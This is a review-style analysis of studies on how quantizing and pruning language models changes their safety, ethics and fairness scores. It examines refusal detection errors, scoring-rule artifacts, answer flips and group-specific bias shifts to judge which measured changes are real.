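Hong and colleagues reason that 4-bit and 8-bit copies roughly inherit the dense model's strengths and faults, so a developer should choose the dense model carefully. Figures from Kharinaev and colleagues support this well, because the choice of model affected safety more than the choice of compression method did. Llama started about 8 points safer than Mistral, and its worst 4-bit copy was still safer than Mistral's best.

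However, a compressed model can score very differently on trustworthiness from the dense model it was made from. In 2024, 4-bit GPTQ raised the ethics score of Llama 2 13B Chat from 54.1 to 76.3. When Kadadekar compressed Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, refusal fell by 68 points. Starting with a good dense model makes a good compressed model more likely, but the compressed model still needs to be tested separately.

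The paper also advises compressing a large model rather than training a small one, at least for developers worried about training costs. Lin and colleagues go further and argue that the compressed model will be more trustworthy. Their comparison of 4-bit Qwen2.5 1.5B with models a third of its size supports this claim, but another pair of their results is evidence against it. Qwen2.5 7B quantized to 4 bits needs about 3.5 GB and scored about 55 overall, while the dense 1.5B model needs about 3 GB and scored 64.9.

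Nearly all of that gap comes from fairness, where the small model scored 72 and the large one under 30. On ethics, the large model was ahead by 6 points. Someone choosing between the two couldn't rely on the advice to quantize the bigger model alone, because they would also need to know which dimension matters for their product.

Lin and colleagues also report that distillation from "a more trustworthy teacher" helps. Qwen2.5 3B rose from 54.9 to 56.5 after distillation from the 7B model, but the 7B model scored only 55.2, lower than its student. The extra training data may have caused the gain, and the comparison doesn't include a 3B model trained on the same data without a teacher.

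A developer who adapts the model further can lose the benefits of a carefully chosen compression method. Asante and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 2 7B jailbreak instructions and asked it to judge immoral acts. It wrongly accepted 10% of them before fine-tuning on mathematics and 92% afterwards.

### Calibration and full evaluation

Hong and colleagues recommend a full evaluation of heavily compressed models because their 2024 results depended so much on chance. The scores of 3-bit GPTQ copies of Llama 2 13B Chat varied by as much as 15 points across three calibration samples. AWQ was steadier but also varied widely at 3 bits, and no sample produced a copy that did well on everything. For instance, when robustness to unusual text was high, the stereotype score was much worse than the dense model's. None of these problems showed up in the MMLU scores.

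The same data raise a problem for the 4-bit sweet spot. GPTQ's 4-bit scores varied by more than 5 points on fairness, ethics and adversarial demonstrations, and the paper treats a loss of 5 points as serious. Three copies can have an acceptable average score even if one of them fails, and a developer normally makes only one copy. By the paper's reasoning, 4-bit GPTQ copies should also get the full evaluation.

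Later work shows that the content of the calibration set matters too. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that safety declines even when the calibration text is harmless, and drops sharply when it contains harmful samples. In *UniComp*, calibrating on mathematics and science questions instead of web text raised the GSM8K score of a pruned Llama 3.1 8B from 36.9% to 55%, but brought no significant gain for quantized models.

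Compression methods that don't use random calibration can also cause problems. The default 4-bit method in Kaya's study rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value and uses no calibration text, but it still changed how two of the three models behaved. Advice limited to calibrated models would not have covered either of them.

The settings used to run a model can matter as much as its weights. Many servers also compress the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested this compression on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral 7B lost 15% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%. They found no bit-width that was safe for every model. A developer who tests only the weights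 could therefore miss a loss of safety caused by compressing the cache.

Full evaluation takes a lot of resources, so simpler screening is attractive. Kadadekar built a screen that tracks how the opening words and length of a model's refusals change after compression. Out of 45 compressed copies, it flagged all ten that had lost refusals while keeping all or nearly all of their quality, and it cleared 23 as low risk. However, Kadadekar tuned the screen on those same 45 copies and warns that it needs recalibrating for other setups.

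### Models released in 4-bit form

All of this advice assumes that a dense original exists. A developer can instead build the rounding into training, a technique called quantization-aware training, and release only the 4-bit weights. Kaya's study excludes such models. The 2024 study and *UniComp* also quantize models only after training, so their results may not apply to models trained this way.

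Without a 16-bit version to compare against, a buyer cannot calculate how much trustworthiness the 4-bit model retained or check how its answers differ prompt by prompt. The buyer can still test whether the released model refuses harmful requests or leaks personal details, and compare it with other models of similar size. The original developer may be better placed than usual, because any safety tests it ran on the final 4-bit model apply directly to the model people use.

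## Whether the measured changes are real: refusals, scoring rules and individual answers

In the 2024 experiment, 4-bit quantization seemed to make Llama 2 13B Chat more trustworthy. Its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ. With GPTQ, the gap between men and women in the income-prediction test also shrank by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Hong and colleagues describe such gains as almost free compared with safety training. But rounding a model's weights adds no information about ethics or gender, so the scores may have improved without the model's behaviour becoming more trustworthy.

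### How refusals affect the ethics and fairness scores

The 13B models refused many prompts. The original DecodingTrust benchmark leaves refusals out of its ethics and fairness scores, so a model that refuses most questions is scored only on the few it answers. Hong and colleagues include refusals in both scores. In their ethics tests, declining to judge an immoral act counts as recognizing that it is wrong. In their fairness tests, a refusal counts as a prediction of low income, and they call refusing everyone alike a "fair failure".

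Under the fairness rule, a model can score better by refusing to answer questions. Suppose that, among people who earn a high income, a model predicts this for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, a gap of 20 points. If it then refuses half the questions at random, the rates fall to 30% and 20%, and the gap falls to 10 points, even though the model treats men and women no more equally when it does answer.

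Something like this happened with the 8-bit GPTQ copy, which refused over half the questions. The authors concede that it was fair but ineffective at predicting income. They report that the 4-bit copy refused no more often than the dense model, which would mean that refusals don't explain its gain in fairness. But in their appendix they attribute the fairness of quantized models on prompts with examples to "high refusal rates", without exempting the 4-bit copy. They also don't report how accurate the income predictions were. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would get a perfect fairness score, so the 4-bit copy may have become fairer, or it may just have given the same answer more often.

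Refusals cannot explain the ethics gain with GPTQ, because the 4-bit copy refused less than the dense model, which should have lowered its score under the new rule. It improved most clearly on prompts that add an excuse to an immoral act, such as "But it was accidental," where it accepted far fewer of the excuses.

That is a real change in behaviour, but not necessarily a better grasp of morality. The excuse test uses only immoral acts, so a model that became more willing to call anything wrong would score better on it but could do worse on ordinary moral questions. The appendix reports lower ethics scores at fewer bits when the prompt had no examples. Hong and colleagues argue that 4-bit quantization brought out moral knowledge the model already had, but they illustrate this with only one example, from the AWQ copy.

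The paper is also inconsistent about 3 bits. According to the appendix text, 3-bit copies did better on excuses and much worse on jailbreak prompts, but the bullet points below it give the reverse. Hong and colleagues' abstract on Hong's site lists privacy as an improvement, but the paper gives this little support, because the low-bit copies generally leaked more private information than the dense model.

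### Separating a true change from a measurement error

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, examined this kind of problem directly. They tested eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Their 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), rounds activations as well as weights, while their 4-bit method, NF4, rounds only weights. They treat every score as the reading of an instrument, such as a list of phrases that detects refusals, and split the effect of quantization in two:

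measured change = true change + change in the instrument's error

Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests both before and after quantization. A detector with no false alarms catches 90% of the dense model's refusals, so the measured refusal rate is 54%. The quantized model words its refusals differently, so the detector catches only 80% of them and the measured rate falls to 48%. That is a drop of 6 points, even though the true rate is unchanged.

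A detector's errors do less harm if its error rates are the same for both models. Suppose it catches 90% of refusals in each model and flags no other replies. If true refusal falls from 60% to 50%, the measured rate falls from 54% to 45%. This understates the 10-point loss as 9 points, but it cannot create a false loss or reverse a real one. In general, if π is the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals the detector catches and c the share of other replies it correctly leaves unflagged, the measured rate is sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π). If s or c changes with precision, the measured rate can change when π does not, or move in the opposite direction.

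The 2024 study may contain both kinds of error. Hong and colleagues warn that Llama 2 13B Chat did badly on a test of recent knowledge because it tended not to put its answer at the start of its reply, and the benchmark cut the reply off. If a dense model already fails for this reason, compression can't lower its score much further, so the test could miss real damage.

The toxicity tests detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "cannot fulfill that request". If the 3-bit GPTQ copy worded its refusals differently, its low refusal rate could partly be a detection error. But a separate automated rater also scored its replies as more toxic in almost every setting, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

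### What the audit found

To measure refusals, Abbas and colleagues gave each model 520 harmful requests. Their first detector searched the opening 200 characters of each reply for 30 phrases, such as "I can't". It missed refusals that came after a long preamble and many from one model family that used curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. After fixing both faults, they measured an average fall in refusals of 4.7 points at 4 bits across the eight models. They then had two people label 100 replies and used the labels to estimate what the fall consisted of.

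| What the model did in place of a detected refusal | Share of the 4.7-point fall |
|---|---|
| Gave harmful help | 2.6 points |
| Neither refused nor gave harmful help | about 1.0 point |
| Still refused, but the detector missed it | 1.1 points |

So only a little over half of the apparent loss of safety came from a rise in harmful compliance. That rise was 2.6 points when scored by one automated judge and 3.0 when scored by another.

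The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The estimate assumes that people would label similar replies the same way at both precisions. If the true rate of harmful help among such replies were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the rise would disappear. A sample of 100 labelled replies is too small to rule that out. The two annotators also agreed only modestly before they resolved their differences.

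Kadadekar bases the "hidden dangers" on falls in refusals rather than rises in harmful help. Most of those falls were large enough to be serious even if only half of the lost refusals became harmful help.

Multiple-choice tests were even less dependable. One way to score them is to attach each possible answer to the question separately and see which one the model assigns the highest probability. Another is to list the answers as A, B and so on, and see which letter the model picks. Across 64 comparisons, the effects of quantization under these two rules had a correlation of only 0.10. If random noise were the only source of disagreement, the correlation could have been about 0.77.

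The table shows how much the rule mattered for SmolLM2 1.7B at 4 bits, on 2,000 questions where the model chooses between a correct answer and an invented one.

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate answers, average probability per token | +9.8 points |
| Separate answers, total probability | +0.8 points |
| Lettered answers, original order | −13.6 points |
| Lettered answers, average of both orders | −7.3 points |

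A researcher could report a large gain, no real change or a large loss from the same model and questions, partly because small models often choose an option by its position rather than its content. SmolLM2 135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer always came first and 0.5% when it always came second. Quantization to 4 bits changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option, which can look like a change in knowledge on a test with lettered options.

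Changing which prompts the computer processed together altered 0.8 to 6.4% of the 8-bit answers, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits. In two of the six models tested, this regrouping changed more answers than quantization did. Abbas and colleagues traced the effect to the rounding of activations. GPTQ and AWQ round only weights, so Hong's 8-bit results probably don't have this problem. The SmoothQuant results in *UniComp* might, because SmoothQuant also rounds activations.

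These percentages can't be applied directly to a 13B model. The audit includes no models that large and tests neither GPTQ nor AWQ. Some of its models answered little better than chance, and three refused few harmful requests even at 16 bits. A 13B model usually handles multiple-choice questions better and should be less affected by their order. But Llama 2 13B Chat refused so often that it had its own measurement problem, and the formula applies to models of any size.

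### Answers that change while the average does not

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) examines individual answers from larger models, including Llama 2 13B Chat, the model at the centre of Hong's study. It counts "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. Across seven capability tests and six quantization schemes, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The table gives the paper's MMLU results for Llama 2 13B Chat, including wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers.

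| Method | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8(), 8-bit | 3.2% | 7.7% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 9.3% | 17.2% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6.1% | 14.4% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 6.0% | 14.6% |

If the dense model gets 550 of 1,000 questions right, then at the GPTQ rates about 34 right answers become wrong and 65 wrong answers change. If a third of those 65 become correct, the model gains 22 right answers. Its accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 56 answers have flipped between right and wrong.

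Wrong answers change more often because the model was less sure of them. On MMLU, Llama 2 13B Chat's first choice led its second by 0.72 in probability when it was right but by only 0.44 when it was wrong, and rounding errors can more easily reverse a smaller lead. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 27-billion-parameter model. Questions on which that model was less than 70% confident made up 18% of the test but accounted for 79 to 99% of the flips, depending on the format.

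Gains and losses in accuracy can cancel almost exactly. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B judged which of two answers was better. Rounding the model to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions but raised its accuracy by only 0.07 points.

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter because a compressed model is supposed to replace the original without users noticing. That is reasonable, but a flip is weak evidence of harm, because the original model may have been nearly undecided, making its answer almost as arbitrary as the compressed model's. Some flips also come from ordinary noise, as the regrouped batches show, so a flip count needs a baseline from running the same model twice under slightly different conditions. A flip count also doesn't distinguish a model that starts helping with a dangerous request from one that starts refusing a harmless request, though the first change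 is worse for trustworthiness.

### Opposite changes for different groups

Flips are more worrying when they favour some groups of people over others. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with five quantized versions of each on 13 bias datasets. In one dataset of conversations, 21% of responses flipped even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. In the same model, bias could grow by as much as 18.6% for one group while shrinking by 14.1% for another. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, were not consistently more stable.

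Some of this flipping may come from the scoring. A safety classifier judged the conversations, and it raised many false alarms on two of the other datasets. On BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, 13 to 14% of responses flipped. The correct answer to the questions used here is always that the text does not give enough information, but the models assigned that option almost no probability under Hua and colleagues' scoring rule. Their answers were therefore almost always one of two groups of people, often with little difference in probability between them.

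In the audit by Abbas and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B chose "unknown" on 0.6% of such questions under a similar rule and on 47.8% when the prompt listed lettered options. This kind of noise could also have weakened the correlation between capability and fairness in *UniComp*.

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for opposing changes in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, using 11 quantization and pruning methods. One of their tests, WinoBias, measures whether a model links occupations to men or women in stereotyped ways. Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B to 3 bits with a method called OmniQuant raised the model's stereotyped choices by about 6 points for men and lowered them by about 4 for women, so the overall score barely changed. Removing 15% of the model's layers raised them by about 7 points for men and lowered them by about 9 for women.

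The largest changes that Wu and colleagues report are less certain. After 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT, Llama's stereotyped choices for the word "secretary" fell by 53.1 points, compared with 2.2 overall, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 14 points to a fall of 78. In another case, stereotyped answers about people with Down's syndrome rose by 37.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Wu and colleagues chose these cases because they were the largest among many small groups, and the largest of many noisy estimates usually overstates the true change. The changes for men and women are better evidence because those groups are much bigger.

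Pruning can also change a model's overall bias while barely changing its perplexity, a standard quality measure for which lower is better. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, asked three models 12,148 BBQ questions, five times each, at several levels of pruning. The table shows the results after Wanda removed half the weights. Guessing would give about 33% stereotyped answers.

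| Model | Perplexity, before and after | Stereotyped answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.37 → 4.52 | 28.2% → 51.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.94 → 13.10 | 6.5% → 6.5% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 4.44 → 5.66 | 14.9% → 14.4% |

Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3.5%, while its stereotyped answers rose by 84% relative to the original. Gemma's perplexity rose much more and its bias did not change. Perplexity was therefore a poor indicator of the change in bias for both models, although a broader capability test might have detected the damage to Mistral.

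Rath and Maliakkal also report that 47 to 59% of questions that had drawn unbiased answers drew stereotyped ones after pruning, but the pruning had removed 70% of the weights. The pruned models gave stereotyped answers 33 to 41% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing, and their perplexity had risen by at least 63%, so few developers would want to deploy them.

The Mistral result strengthens Hong's case for joint evaluation, and the opposing changes for men and women show that an overall bias score can miss a problem. But after the audit, a change in one trust score justifies investigation without proving that the model has become less trustworthy. A developer can be more confident that the change is real if it also appears under a second scoring rule and exceeds the difference between repeated runs, and if people who read a sample of the changed answers agree with the score.

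None of these studies measured such changes in a deployed service. They used benchmark questions, and even the tests that Rath and Maliakkal ran on Apple hardware measured file size and speed rather than effects on users. An operator could learn more by running the dense and compressed models on the same real requests and comparing the results for each group of users.
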